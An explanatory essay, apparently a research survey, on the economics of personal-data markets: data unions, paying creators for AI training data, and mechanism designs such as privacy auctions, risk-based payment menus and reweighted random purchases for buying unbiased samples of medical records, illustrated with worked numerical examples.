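Since one person's data can help some people and hurt others, a ban would prevent the gains as well as the harm. Sun proposes letting customers veto the use of someone else's record in setting their own price. In the model, this does better than both a ban and no regulation, because customers block exactly the uses that hurt them. In practice, they would have to know whether a record would raise or lower their price, and an insurer might infer something about a customer from a veto.

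### Data unions

The twins could also solve their problem by bargaining together. If they agreed that neither would sell without the other's consent, the platform would have to offer them at least 3.5, and it would choose not to buy. A data union does this on a larger scale. *Data Cooperatives* (Mendonça, Di Marzo and Abdennadher, 2025) distinguishes data unions, which negotiate with outside buyers for better terms, from data cooperatives, whose members own the organization and govern the use of their pooled data, typically with one vote each.

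Several economic models support the case for data unions. In *Competitive Markets for Personal Data*, Galperti, Liu and Perego (2024) find that even a competitive market in which consumers own their data misallocates the data, because intermediaries control access to it. Their three remedies are unions, a tax on data trades, and prices that depend on the data's intended use. In *Data Union and Regulation in a Data Economy*, Cong and Mayer point out that users acting alone also ignore how their data affect competition and firms' willingness to invest. They think a union can coordinate users where privacy rules and data markets cannot.

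A union has to be very large to have much power, though. If all ten of the perfectly similar people with noisy records sell, the platform learns 0.91 units about each. If five go on strike, it still learns 0.83 units about each of the ten, including the strikers, and if nine do, it still learns 0.5. Unions have more leverage when people's data differ more, but in that case members also harm one another less by selling separately. Mendonça and colleagues list coordination, growth and keeping members engaged among the main difficulties of data cooperatives, and a union that needs nearly everyone to join would face all of them.

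In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary consumers form joint ventures to bargain with AI developers over payment, permitted uses and reporting. They explain low prices differently. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Joint bargaining would reduce competition among sellers, which also creates a legal problem for large groups.

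Competition law exists largely to stop sellers from acting together to raise prices. Vincent and colleagues suggest that this may be the most basic obstacle for people selling their data, who may not organize at all if they fear prosecution. The researchers ask regulators such as the FTC and the US Department of Justice for guidance or a "safe harbor", a rule specifying which joint ventures are lawful. They also note that US states may be able to shield some arrangements from federal antitrust law.

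Their paper is a proposal and doesn't test how such bargaining would turn out. It concedes in a footnote that collective action could create unhealthy "labor cartel" conditions. A union strong enough to make buyers pay for the harm to its members could also charge far more than the cost of that harm, which would prevent some useful sales.

### Creative work

Artists and consumers have different things to lose when their data is used, though Vincent and colleagues treat artists' work and consumers' records as parts of one problem. A purchase history is a by-product of shopping, and its use may reveal private information about the shopper. A photographer makes pictures to sell them, often has copyright in them, and may lose customers to a system trained on them.

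*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, November 2026) models a platform that sells the work of two creators, one better than the other, alongside images from an AI trained on both. Without payment for training, the creators earn only from their own sales. If the weaker creator sold too little to cover costs, they would leave and take their training data with them, so the platform keeps creators' work cheap enough to sell.

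Once the platform has to share its AI revenue, that share alone can keep the weaker creator on the platform. The platform then no longer needs to protect the creators' sales, so it raises the price of their work and steers customers to the AI. The table applies the model's formulas to one of Luo and colleagues' examples, in which creators receive 30 percent of revenue.

| | No payment for training | Payment for training |
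|---|---|---|
| Customers buying from the better creator | 35% | 7.5% |
| Customers buying from the weaker creator | 5% | 0% |
| Customers using the AI | 60% | 92.5% |
| Price of creators' work | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Price of AI images | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Better creator's revenue | 0.037 | 0.090 |
| Weaker creator's revenue | 0.005 | 0.076 |

The AI is equally good and equally expensive in both columns. Payment makes both creators richer but nearly eliminates the market for their work. Total surplus rises because the AI matches customers' tastes more closely, but customers are worse off. As the AI improves, paid creators lose their remaining sales and earn more from training, whereas unpaid creators' sales stay the same.

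The payments are generous largely because there are only two creators. The platform splits the creators' share of AI revenue equally between them, and at these prices the AI would attract no customers without the weaker creator's data. On a platform with a million photographers, an equal share would be tiny and hardly anyone's departure would matter. When Luo and colleagues instead divide the money according to how much each creator's work improves the AI, a weaker creator who adds very little may earn too little to stay.

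The result also assumes that creators who leave can take their data with them. If the platform has a permanent license to everything they have uploaded, it has less reason to protect their sales even when it pays them nothing for training. The model doesn't show whether photographers who live off training payments would keep taking new pictures.

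## Cheap biased samples, costly unbiased ones, and a design between them

Near-zero prices suit a buyer who can make predictions from whichever records are cheapest. They are much less useful to a researcher who wants to know how common an illness is, because people with the illness may hold out for more money.

### Buying 200 patients' records

The example of patients who skip their pills split the two groups too cleanly. In a more realistic version, a drug company wants to know how many of a hospital's 1,000 patients have a certain condition. Half of the patients hardly mind sharing their records and would sell them for two cents each. The other half want at least $10. The condition affects 10 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second, perhaps because people find it embarrassing. In total, 250 patients have it, or 25 percent. The company knows none of this and plans to buy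 200 records.

In a reverse auction, the company would again buy only from the patients who hardly mind selling their records. It would get 200 records for $4 and an estimate of about 10 percent. Chance would usually move this estimate by less than 2 percentage points, so a second auction would give a similar result, and the company might well think the estimate reliable.

Raising the price doesn't help until it reaches $10. At $9.99 a record, the company would spend $1,998 and still conclude that 10 percent of patients have the condition. If it noticed that half of the patients had declined, it could conclude only that the true rate is between 5 percent (if none of those who declined has the condition) and 55 percent (if all of them do).

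Paying $10 each to 200 patients picked at random would again cost $2,000, and the estimate would usually be within 3 percentage points of 25 percent. About half of the sample would have sold for two cents, so about $1,000 would go to them. The company can't single them out, since they would also ask for $10.

It could, however, buy fewer records. Ten patients picked at random would cost $100 and give an estimate with a typical error of about 14 points, slightly better than the auction's 15-point error. Fifty would cost $500 and reduce the typical error to 6 points. Any cleverer design should be compared with this simple option as well as with the $2,000 purchase.

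### A gamble or a certain payment

In 2012, Aperjis and Huberman proposed a market that keeps the random sample but is designed to save some of the $1,000. They assume the data are already in a database, such as a hospital's, so patients can bargain over the price but can't falsify the records.

Before any buyer arrives, the market-maker asks each patient to choose among three options, such as these:

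- **A:** A buyer has a one-in-five chance of getting your data. You receive $10 if that happens and nothing if it doesn't.
- **B:** A buyer has the same one-in-five chance, and you receive $1 either way.
- **C:** No buyer gets your data, and you receive nothing.

The market-maker repeats the question with different chances and payments. Patients never have to state how much they value their privacy, which Aperjis and Huberman consider a practical advantage.

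Patients who want $10 for their data should choose A, which compensates them in full whenever a buyer uses the data. Under B they would receive $1 but suffer a $10 loss one time in five, leaving them $1 worse off on average. Patients who hardly mind sharing their data are choosing between a gamble worth $2 on average and a certain $1, and will take the dollar only if they are risk-averse enough.

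When a buyer asks for data, the market-maker finds the patients who fit the request and uses their answers to draw up a menu of prices. In one illustration, 100 records cost $100 and 200 cost $250. The buyer picks a size and pays. The market-maker then draws that many patients at random and gives the buyer access to their records. It pays everyone according to the option they chose and keeps a cut.

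A patient who took the certain dollar is as likely to be sampled as one who held out for $10, so the sample stays unbiased even though the two are paid differently.

Suppose all 500 patients who hardly mind choose B. They receive $500 in total, although the company uses only about 100 of their records. About 100 of the other patients receive $10 each, or $1,000 in total. The company therefore pays $1,500, or $7.50 a record, for the same accuracy that would cost $2,000 at a flat price. It saves $500 because the market-maker in effect insures patients against missing out on the $10, and the premium they give up goes to the company.

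### The smallest payment people would accept

The lower the certain payment, the less each person who takes it costs, but the fewer people take it. For each sample size, the market-maker looks for the payment that makes the total bill smallest. Aperjis and Huberman work through a case in which everyone is equally risk-averse, with the utility function

u(x) = 1 − e^(−x)

A utility function measures how much a sum of money is worth to someone, and in the model, people choose the option with the highest average utility. Here x is in dollars. The first dollar adds 0.63 units of utility, the second adds 0.23, and the total never exceeds 1.

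If q is the chance that a buyer gets the data, a patient who hardly minds will accept any certain payment of at least y, where

u(y) = q × u(10) + (1 − q) × u(0)

Since u(0) is 0 and u(10) is almost exactly 1, this becomes

1 − e^(−y) ≈ q, so y ≈ −ln(1 − q)

With a one-in-five chance, y is about 0.22, so patients who hardly mind will settle for 22 cents. Paying that to all 500 of them costs about $112. The other group still costs $1,000, for a total of $1,112, or $5.56 a record. A market-maker who could tell which patients minded would pay about $5 a record, so the design achieves nearly nine tenths of the possible saving.

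| | Cost of 200 records | Cost per record | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse auction | $4 | 2 cents | 10% |
| Flat price | $2,000 | $10 | 25% |
| Gamble or a certain $1 | $1,500 | $7.50 | 25% |
| Gamble or a certain 22 cents | $1,112 | $5.56 | 25% |

The cost per record falls towards $5.50 as the sample gets smaller, and this is the lowest figure Aperjis and Huberman report. When q is small, y is almost equal to q. The patients who hardly mind then cost about $1 for each of their records that the company uses, the others cost $10, and the average is $5.50. When the company wants nearly everybody's data, the gamble is close to a sure thing, so people won't give it up cheaply. The same formula gives this menu for the patient example:

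| Records | Certain payment | Cost | Cost at a flat $10 | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 cents | $276 | $500 | 6.0 points |
| 200 | 22 cents | $1,112 | $2,000 | 2.7 points |
| 500 | 69 cents | $2,847 | $5,000 | 1.4 points |
| 900 | $2.30 | $5,651 | $9,000 | 0.5 points |

A company with $1,112 could also buy 111 records at a flat $10 each, with a typical error of 3.9 points. Even in this favorable case, the design reduces the typical error by only a little over a point for the same money. It has a larger advantage over privacy auctions that add noise to the result. Aperjis and Huberman note that one such auction must pay 95 percent of sellers to come within 8 points two-thirds of the time.

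### Would people take 22 cents?

The utility function describes an extremely cautious person. Since utility never exceeds 1, a one-in-five chance of any prize has an expected utility of at most 0.2. Someone with this function would therefore take a certain 23 cents over a one-in-five chance of a million dollars.

Aperjis and Huberman base their claim that people are risk-averse even over a few dollars on an experiment. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) gave 212 people, most of them students, ten choices between a safe gamble that paid $2.00 or $1.60 and a risky one that paid $3.85 or 10 cents. The chance of the higher prize was the same for both gambles and rose from 10 percent in the first choice to 100 percent in the last. Someone who cares only about the average payment would pick the safe gamble in the first four choices and the risky one in the rest.

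About two thirds of Holt and Laury's participants picked the safe gamble more than four times, about a quarter picked it exactly four times, and the rest picked it less often. These results support the general claim but not the particular utility function above. A person with that function would pick the safe gamble eight times, and only about 4 percent of the participants picked it eight or more times.

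Aperjis and Huberman accept that some sellers will prefer the gamble, which will reduce the saving. If two thirds of the patients who hardly mind took a guaranteed $1 and the rest gambled, the 200 records would cost about $1,667, still a useful discount.

But unlike Holt and Laury's gambles, the market's gamble offers a small chance of winning and pays the losers nothing, and many people like such gambles. In *All over the map*, l'Haridon and Vieider (2019) had 2,939 students in 30 countries choose between gambles and certain sums, with real money at stake. The students tended to overvalue small chances of winning and undervalue large ones. The study's global estimates imply that a typical student values a one-in-five chance of $10 at about $3, although it pays only $2 on average. Such a student would turn down the certain $1, and even a certain $2.

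By the same estimates, a typical student would accept less than the average value of the gamble only if the chance of selection were above about 46 percent. In the United States, the threshold was nearer 30 percent. Under the global estimates, even sampling 600 of 1,000 patients would cut the company's bill only from $6,000 to about $5,730. This is nearly the opposite of the worked example, where small samples bring the largest discount.

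People differ in how much they dislike risk, though, so the market-maker can offer a low certain payment that only the most risk-averse will take. Since this payment never exceeds the gamble's average cost, the design should cost no more than the flat price, but it may save the buyer very little.

The answers may also depend on how well people understand the question. In *Simplicity Equivalents*, Oprea (2022) asked people to value gambles and then to value versions with the risk removed, so that a one-in-five chance of $10 would become a certain payment of one fifth of $10. People misjudged the certain payments in the same direction as the gambles, and nearly as badly. Oprea concludes that much of the apparent taste for long shots comes from the difficulty of working out what they are worth. If so, a market-maker who told patients that option A pays $2 on average might get quite different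 choices from one who didn't, and it is hard to say which choices would reflect what the patients wanted.

### Who pays for the discount

The buyer saves money entirely by paying less to the patients who hardly mind sharing their data. At a flat price, these patients would receive about $1,000 in total. They receive $500 with a guaranteed payment of $1, and $112 with a guaranteed payment of 22 cents. The patients who want $10 gain nothing under either scheme, because their payments only just cover what they lose.

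In the model, the patients who take 22 cents don't regret it, because they are so cautious that the gamble is worth no more than that to them. Still, two patients with identical records could be in the same sample, one paid $10 and the other 22 cents. Anyone who wants a data market because platforms keep too much of the money will probably find that difference hard to defend.

Aperjis and Huberman answer that a market-maker should seek the lowest price that still gives an unbiased sample, because high prices may deter buyers. If the drug company needs 200 records and has only $1,500, it can't pay a flat $10 per record, which would total $2,000, so there is no sale and nobody is paid. The argument is weaker if the company would have paid the $2,000, since the design then just moves money from patients to the company.

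### People who refuse or hold out

The sample is unbiased only if hardly anyone chooses option C. Suppose 100 of the patients who were supposed to accept $10 refuse it. If they are typical of their group, 40 of them have the condition, and the estimate from the remaining 900 patients averages 23 percent, a small error. If they refuse because they have the condition, the estimate falls to 17 percent, and the company would not know which of the two had happened.

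The design's remedy is to raise the payment in option A until almost nobody opts out. This can be expensive, because everyone who chooses A gets the higher payment. If the most reluctant patients won't accept less than $100, the group that used to cost $1,000 costs $10,000, for the same 200 records. Some people may also refuse at any price. MIT Technology Review raised this objection in 2012 and was not convinced that a high enough base price would solve the problem.

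The magazine also predicted that sellers would work out how the market operates and act together to raise their earnings. The design makes this possible because the market-maker sets the payment in option A based on how many people opt out. A large enough group of patients willing to accept $10 could refuse it, wait for $20 and then sell. One patient acting alone would hardly affect the price, but a data union could organize a group refusal and would probably consider that part of its job.

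### Finding the top price

In *Pricing private data*, Gkatzelis, Aperjis and Huberman (2015) try to remove the incentive for sellers to exaggerate their price. In their basic scheme, each seller states the lowest price they would accept. The market-maker drops one of the people who named the highest price, draws a random sample from everyone else and pays each person in the sample that highest price. A patient who hardly minds selling their data has nothing to gain by asking for $50, because whoever names the highest price risks being dropped and earning nothing. Dropping one person out of 1,000 introduces almost no bias.

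Two friends could still cheat if one named an absurdly high price and accepted being dropped, so that the other would be paid that price if drawn and they could split the money. The market-maker can guard against this by dropping several of the highest bidders and using a lower bid to set the price. That makes the sample more biased, because it drops the people who claim to mind sharing their data most.

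The market-maker may have to drop people even if everyone is honest. If a single patient sincerely wants a million dollars, the basic scheme pays that much for every record. Unless the market-maker already knows a price that will satisfy everybody, it has to make some trade-off between cost and bias.

### Bundling many buyers

Having many buyers undermines the original design, though it ought to help sellers. A patient who may sell to 200 buyers, each drawing a separate sample, will be in some samples and not in others, so the patient's total pay will be close to the average. That leaves little risk to insure against, so even a cautious patient won't accept much less than the average.

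Gkatzelis and colleagues restore the sellers' risk by giving buyers overlapping samples. The market-maker puts all the sellers in a random order once. A buyer who wants 100 records gets those of the first 100 people on the list, and a buyer who wants 200 gets those of the first 200. Each sample is unbiased on its own, because every seller had the same chance of being near the top. But each seller now faces much more risk, because their data will sell either a great many times or not at all.

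The example has 1,000 sellers and a top price of $10. Fifty buyers want 100 records each and 150 buyers want 200 each, so the average seller would make 35 sales and earn $350. Half of the sellers don't mind selling and are risk-averse, with the utility function 1 − e^(−0.002x). The other half aren't risk-averse and keep the gamble.

| | Separate samples | One shared order |
|---|---|---|
| What a seller might earn | Close to $350 for nearly everyone | $2,000 for 100 people, $1,500 for 100, nothing for 800 |
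| Certain payment a risk-averse seller accepts | $347 | $107 |
| Average price per record | $9.96 | $6.53 |

They prove that no other way of drawing unbiased samples of these sizes would get risk-averse sellers to accept less.

The utility function in this example implies far less risk aversion than the one from 2012. A patient with this function would want $1.98 in place of a one-in-five chance of $10, compared with 22 cents under the 2012 function. This raises the cost of the drug company's 200 records from $1,112 to $1,992. So unless people are extremely cautious about small sums, nearly all of the saving has to come from bundling.

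There is decent evidence that people become more cautious as the stakes rise. When Holt and Laury multiplied the prizes by 20 and paid them in cash, the share of risk-averse participants rose from about two thirds to about four fifths. Hypothetical prizes of the same size made little difference, so a market-maker would learn little from hypothetical questions. *Pay Few Subjects but Pay Them Well* cites several later experiments in which larger prizes also increased risk aversion.

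Those results make bundling more plausible than the single-sale version, but they don't show that sellers would accept $107. Holt and Laury's largest prize was $346.50, and the losing outcomes still paid something. L'Haridon and Vieider found a liking for long shots with prizes of about €20, but it might weaken when the alternative is a certain $107. To find out, someone would have to offer people a one-in-five chance of $1,500 or more.

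Bundling has other drawbacks. If 150 drug companies all study the same 200 patients and that sample happens to be unrepresentative, it will mislead them all in the same direction, so agreement among their results is much weaker evidence than it seems. Those patients also bear all of the privacy exposure.

The exposure may be less serious than it sounds, because the hundredth company to see a medical record probably does less harm than the first. Gkatzelis and colleagues prove that if this is true of every seller, one shared order costs at most twice as much as the cheapest way of drawing the samples. No method can guarantee a better ratio without knowing how the required payments rise with the number of buyers.

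Setting the price is also circular. Patients need to know how many buyers there will be before they can value the gamble, and buyers usually want to know the price before they decide how much to buy. Gkatzelis and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the market-maker knows what buyers want and that price doesn't affect demand. They leave open the question of when a market with price-sensitive buyers could settle on a price below the flat one.

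### Matching similar sellers

A newer design, in *Algorithms to the Rescue* (2025), doesn't depend on how people feel about risk. According to the Haskayne School of Business' *SOLD!* (2025), it pairs people with similar characteristics and attitudes to privacy, who then compete in an auction. The person who asks for less sells their data at the other's asking price, while the loser's data stay private. Since a seller's bid decides only whether they win, not what they receive, they have no reason to exaggerate.

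With perfect matching, the drug company could form 200 pairs, each with two patients who want $10 or two who hardly mind. It would pay $10 in about half the pairs and two cents in the rest, for a total of about $1,000. Its estimate would still average 25 percent. In an online appendix, Birkhead, Eshghi and colleagues prove a similar result for their own model, where the design costs about half as much as a flat price high enough to remove the bias.

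The design depends on pairing patients who mind about equally. If the company paired patients without regard to how much they minded, half of the pairs would contain one patient of each kind, and the one who hardly minded would win and collect $10. The 200 records would cost about $1,500, and the estimate would average 17.5 percent. The researchers say that their results hold even when the matching is imperfect, but the market-maker still needs some information about which patients are alike. It can't rely on the prices people name, because a patient who hardly minds could then ask for $9.99, get matched with someone who wants $10, and win.

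The idea came from conversations with Numerous Limited, a former company that used shoppers' data to improve online stores. The researchers told the Haskayne School of Business that they had no immediate plans to try it with another firm.

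## Auctions and random purchases that correct for who sells

The drug company wants to know how many of the hospital's 1,000 patients have the condition, but it doesn't need to know which ones. If the hospital released only a deliberately imprecise total, each patient would give up much less than a whole record and might accept much less money. Several designs start from this idea. Others let the company see the records, with cheap ones bought more often than expensive ones and the results corrected for that afterwards.

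### Privacy loss by the unit

*Selling Privacy at Auction* (Ghosh and Roth, 2011) treats privacy loss as something a buyer can purchase in varying amounts. It measures this loss with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person. A calculation meets the limit at level ε if changing one person's data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, which is about 1 + ε when ε is small.

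The limit also covers whatever follows from the result. If a patient has a 5 percent chance that an insurer will turn them down, then at an ε of 0.02 the use of their data can raise that chance to about 5.1 percent at most. Ghosh and Roth therefore assume that

loss = v × ε

where v is larger for people who mind more. A patient with a v of $10 would want 20 cents at an ε of 0.02.

The usual way to meet the limit is to add random noise to the count, with a typical size of 1/ε, or 50 patients here. More noise reduces each patient's loss and therefore their payment, but it makes the company's answer less accurate.

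### Paying 950 patients 20 cents each

In Ghosh and Roth's auction, the hospital already holds the records, so patients can lie about v but not about their condition. Suppose the company can tolerate an error of 8 percentage points. Everyone states their v, and the auction selects the 950 patients with the lowest v. It pays each of them what the patient with the next-lowest v would have needed, so nobody gains by exaggerating. It then counts how many of the 950 have the condition, adds 25 as a guess for the missing 50 patients, and adds the noise.

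The guess is off by at most 25 patients, and two times in three the noise adds less than 55, for a total error of less than 80 patients, or 8 percentage points. This is still a reverse auction that buys from the cheapest sellers, but it leaves out too few people to skew the result by much.

The auction has to pay a large share of the patients because its answer can hardly depend on anyone it doesn't pay. If it left out a large group, the answer would be nearly the same whether all of them had the condition or none did, so it would be badly wrong in one of those cases. Drawing 200 patients at random doesn't avoid the problem, since everyone who might have been drawn loses some privacy and needs some payment. But this auction pays 95 percent of patients, which is more than the proven minimum. By Ghosh and Roth's theorem, an error of 8 percentage points requires buying from at least 68 percent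 of patients, and 95 percent becomes unavoidable only at an error of about 1.25 points.

Another version of the auction starts with a fixed budget and finds the best accuracy that budget can buy. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients, half with a v of two cents and half with a v of $10.

| Budget | Patients paid | Payment each | ε | Error, at least two times in three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
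| $100 | 909 | 11 cents | 0.011 | Under 15 points |
| $190 | 950 | 20 cents | 0.02 | Under 8 points |
| $1,000 | 990 | $1 | 0.1 | Under 1.6 points |

A v of $10 is a price per unit of ε, so these amounts aren't comparable with the earlier prices for whole records. For the same reason, Aperjis and Huberman were a little unfair to criticize the auction for the 95 percent. That figure counts the people who sell but doesn't measure how little each of them sells.

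If the hospital had 100,000 patients, the same accuracy would still cost $190 in total, because each person's data would matter less and the company could use a much smaller ε. Each seller would receive about a fifth of a cent, which is less than it costs to send the money.

### When the price gives people away

The auction protects patients' records but uses the prices they name without protecting them. Ghosh and Roth describe a woman who sees a cancer specialist and then sharply raises the price of her medical data, so that anyone who notices can guess why. Pai and Roth (2013) point out in *Privacy and Mechanism Design* that the prices stated in a survey of AIDS might fall into a high cluster and a low one. The surveyor would then have a fair idea of how common the disease is before buying any data.

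To compensate people fully, a buyer would also have to pay for what their prices reveal. Ghosh and Roth prove that this is impossible if v has no upper limit. Any mechanism in which people report their prices, those prices are protected, everyone's loss is covered and total payments are finite can produce an estimate no better than a guess.

The argument starts with two hospitals, one where every patient has the condition and one where no patient does. The result can distinguish them only if it depends on patients' data enough that the values of ε across all patients add up to at least 0.29. If v is $1 million for every patient, covering their losses costs at least $288,000.

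The company sees the total bill, so the bill must not reveal anyone's price either. Under differential privacy, a bill that is impossible when everyone has a v of $1 million must also be impossible when everyone has a v of two cents. Otherwise, a small bill would prove that some people had named low prices. The company would therefore have to pay at least $288,000 even to patients who hardly mind. The same applies to a v of $1 billion or any other figure, so no finite bill is high enough.

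If the company refused to consider any v above, say, $100, then, as Ghosh and Roth acknowledge, people above the limit would stay away and the selection bias that the auction was supposed to remove would return.

*Redrawing the Boundaries on Purchasing Data from Privacy-Sensitive Individuals* (Nissim, Vadhan and Xiao, 2014) shows that the result holds even if outsiders see only the estimate and not the payments, as long as the mechanism gives people who don't mind losing privacy a reason to say so. Without that condition, the buyer could pay everyone whatever they ask and publish a noisy count. This would fully compensate everyone, but they would all ask for very large sums.

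They also offer a solution for cases where people with the condition mind revealing it more than people without it do, and where people care about revealing their price only because it hints at whether they have the condition. Their mechanism compensates everyone for their loss on a fixed budget. Its error is at most the number of people whose v is too high for the budget, plus some noise, so the result is accurate enough to use if there are ten such people but not if there are 500.

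A related problem affects markets that let each seller choose a personal privacy level, ε. *Limits of Personalizing Differential Privacy Budgets* (2026) proves that if people's chosen levels can vary freely along with their data, the strictest level applies to everyone, so the buyer gains nothing from people who would have accepted a looser one. Most work on personal levels avoids this by separating the level from the data, but a buyer of medical records can't rely on that separation.

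### Offers that people can't avoid

In *Take it or Leave it*, Ligett and Roth (2012) get around the impossibility result by not compensating everyone. A surveyor stops random people in the street and offers to pay them for an answer that can be checked. If too many refuse, the surveyor moves on to a new group and offers more. Once nearly everyone in a group accepts, the surveyor adds noise to that group's answers and publishes the result. So few people in that group have refused that their absence can't bias the result much.

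People can turn down the offer in Ligett and Roth's "Harassment Mechanism", but they can't avoid the question, and refusing may itself suggest that they have something to hide. The surveyor pays them nothing for that loss of privacy. Some people will therefore accept less than their answer is worth to them, because refusing would harm their privacy too. This helps the estimate, but it would be an odd basis for a market meant to compensate people.

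The method also needs a very large number of people. With the constants in Ligett and Roth's proof, an error of 8 points requires at least 15,625 people in every round, and the surveyor keeps raising the offer until about 99 percent of the people in a round accept. If reaching that share took an offer of $10, and offers started at $1.15 and rose by 15 percent a round, the surveyor would reach a high enough offer in round 17, having approached nearly 800,000 people in total. Ligett and Roth did not try to find smaller constants, so a practical version might need far fewer people.

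### Payments that depend on the answer

In *Approximately Optimal Auctions for Selling Privacy when Costs are Correlated with Data*, Fleischer and Lyu (2012) describe a buyer who offers everyone the same contract instead of asking them to name a price. The payment depends on the contents of each person's record.

Suppose that at an ε of 0.1, the minimum payments that patients with the condition would accept range evenly from nothing to $20, while the other patients' minimums range evenly from nothing to $5. If the company offered everyone $4, it would get 50 of the 250 patients with the condition and 600 of the 750 without it, so about 8 percent of the sample would have the condition. Instead, it offers $16 if the record shows the condition and $4 if it doesn't. In both groups, 80 percent accept, so the sample has the correct rate of 25 percent. Because both groups are equally likely to accept,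 a patient's decision reveals nothing about their health.

A payment of $16 would reveal it, so the design adds noise to the payments too. At an ε of 0.1, the typical noise is ten times the difference between the two payments, or $120. The contract guarantees only the average payment, and nearly half of the patients who accepted would owe the company money.

The company also has to know the lowest payments that people with the condition would accept, even though it doesn't know how many of them there are. If those payments actually ranged up to $40, only 40 percent of these people would accept $16. The company, still assuming 80 percent had accepted, would estimate the condition's rate at 12.5 percent, half the true figure.

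### Random purchase with reweighting

*Conducting Truthful Surveys, Cheaply* (Roth and Schoenebeck, 2012) does not use differential privacy. The buyer sees the records it buys, and each person has a single cost for selling their record. The buyer purchases cheap records more often than expensive ones and weights each record by 1 divided by the probability of buying it, so a record with a one-in-five chance of being bought counts five times.

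In the original example, 50 of the 500 patients who would sell a whole record for two cents have the condition, as do 200 of the 500 who want $10. The company buys all 500 cheap records and each expensive one with a probability of 0.2. It gets 50 patients with the condition from the first group and, on average, 40 from the second. It counts each of those 40 five times, which gives 50 + 200 = 250, the correct total.

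The company can't pay the first group two cents, though, because those patients could claim to want $10 and have a one-in-five chance of getting it, which is worth $2 on average. If they care only about the average, the company has to pay them about $2 each to answer honestly. The 500 cheap records therefore cost about $1,000, and the 100 expensive ones cost another $1,000.

For the same $2,000, the company could have bought 200 random records at a flat $10. The new design gets it 600 records, and the extra 400 are effectively free because the patients who hardly mind receive about $1,000 in total either way. But the extra records only reduce the typical error from about 2.7 points to about 2.2, assuming the company buys exactly 100 of the expensive records. Nearly all of the remaining error comes from those 100 records, which each count five times. To make the cheap records cheaper as well,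 the company would have to rely on sellers' dislike of risk, as Aperjis and Huberman's menu does.

Roth and Schoenebeck prove that random offers can replace any such scheme in which sellers do best by stating their true price, with the same estimate and the same average cost. Each patient states the lowest price they would accept, and the company then draws a random offer of $10 with probability 0.2 and two cents otherwise. If the offer is at least as high as the stated price, the company buys the record at the offered price. Patients who exaggerate their price can't raise the offer and may lose the sale.

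*Optimal Data Acquisition for Statistical Estimation* (Chen, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) works out the best purchase probabilities for a given budget. In its example, a health agency takes a scale to a public place to estimate people's average weight. Stepping on it has a cost of $0 for half the people, $4 for a quarter and $8 for the rest. The agency can spend $7 per person, which isn't enough to pay everybody $8. The best menu offers $7.20 for a certain weighing, or $8 for a weighing that happens with probability 0.8. People with costs of $0 or $4 have no reason to turn down the first option, and people with a cost of $8 choose the second. The agency multiplies the weights recorded under the second option by 5/4 to make up for the weighings that don't happen.

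When the budget is very tight, the best probability of choosing someone is inversely proportional to the square root of that person's cost, so the agency weighs someone who costs four times as much half as often. This cost includes the extra money the buyer must pay cheaper sellers to keep them from posing as expensive ones. In the hospital example, each record from a reluctant patient costs the company $20 in total, $10 for that patient and $10 for the patients who hardly mind.

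### Accepting some bias

That extra cost becomes a serious problem if a few people demand very high prices. Suppose ten of the 1,000 patients want $1,000 each. If the company paid everyone that price, its $2,000 budget would buy two records. With reweighting, it could buy from each of the ten with a probability of 1 in 500. But everyone else could then gain about $2 on average by posing as one of the ten, so the company would spend nearly its whole budget on paying them enough not to lie. If it bought one of the ten records, it would have to count it 500 times. Leaving the ten patients out would shift the estimate by less than 1 point.

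In *Prior-free Data Acquisition for Accurate Statistical Estimation*, Chen and Zheng (2018) accept this kind of bias when it helps the buyer, who wants the narrowest range that is very likely to contain the true average. A slightly biased sample can give a narrower range than an unbiased one if it is much cheaper.

Liao, Su and colleagues (2021), in *The Privacy Paradox and Optimal Bias-Variance Trade-offs in Data Acquisition*, let the buyer choose how to weight bias against chance error, then find the purchase probabilities that minimize the worst case. They also allow for data externalities, which again make data cheaper. If a patient would lose $10 by selling and $6 by staying out while others sell, the company needs to pay only the $4 difference.

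The company then gets a better estimate for its money, but the patient is $6 worse off than if nobody had sold. A buyer who looked only at accuracy per dollar would see this as an improvement.

### What buyers and sellers would have to know

All of these papers prove what would happen if people behaved as the models assume. None of them involved offers to real sellers, and some of the assumptions would be hard to meet.

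Most designs that reweight records assume that the buyer knows how people's costs are distributed. Chen, Immorlica and colleagues suggest estimating the distribution from past surveys or spending part of the budget to learn it. A mistake about the distribution does less damage here than in Fleischer and Lyu's design, because the weights depend only on probabilities that the buyer has set. The buyer may overspend or get a less precise answer, but the estimate stays unbiased unless some people want more than the highest price on offer. Chen and Zheng remove the assumption. In their design, sellers arrive in random order, the buyer learns from the prices that earlier sellers named, and the variance of the estimate is at most a constant multiple of what a fully informed buyer could achieve. However, they have to assume that naming a price reveals nothing sensitive, and this assumption fails in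 Ghosh and Roth's impossibility result.

The data also have to be verifiable, which is a reasonable requirement for hospital records, blood samples or a weight on a scale, but not for a diary of what somebody ate. Under differential privacy, no single answer changes the result much, so people gain little by lying, but Pai and Roth note that for the same reason they also gain little by telling the truth.

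Newer mechanisms are designed to pay for honesty directly. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (2025) pays contributors according to how their data compare with everyone else's, so that each does best by being honest if the others are honest. *Incentivizing Truthful Data Contributions in a Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (2025) proves that, in its setting, no useful mechanism can make honesty the best choice whatever the others do. Both papers concern contributors who collect data, and the second treats their costs as public knowledge. This setting fits laboratories better than patients. A single patient who reports a rare disease will look out of line with everyone else whether or not the report is true.

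Finally, people have to know what their privacy is worth to them. Ghosh and Roth base v on the value of everything in a person's future that the published result might affect, which hardly anyone could estimate. Differential privacy also only caps the loss at v × ε. Nissim and colleagues point out that if the true loss can be anywhere below that cap, people in Ghosh and Roth's auction may no longer have a reason to state v honestly.

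The formula can also give strange predictions. Ligett and Roth imagine a passer-by who is offered $100 to join a survey. If her loss depended only on ε, which describes the survey as a whole, it would be the same whether she joined or not, so she ought to accept one cent. Pai and Roth mention the anger over Facebook's Graph Search, which made it easier to find information that users had already made public and so, by the formula, took away no one's privacy.

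## Experiments on what people ask for their data

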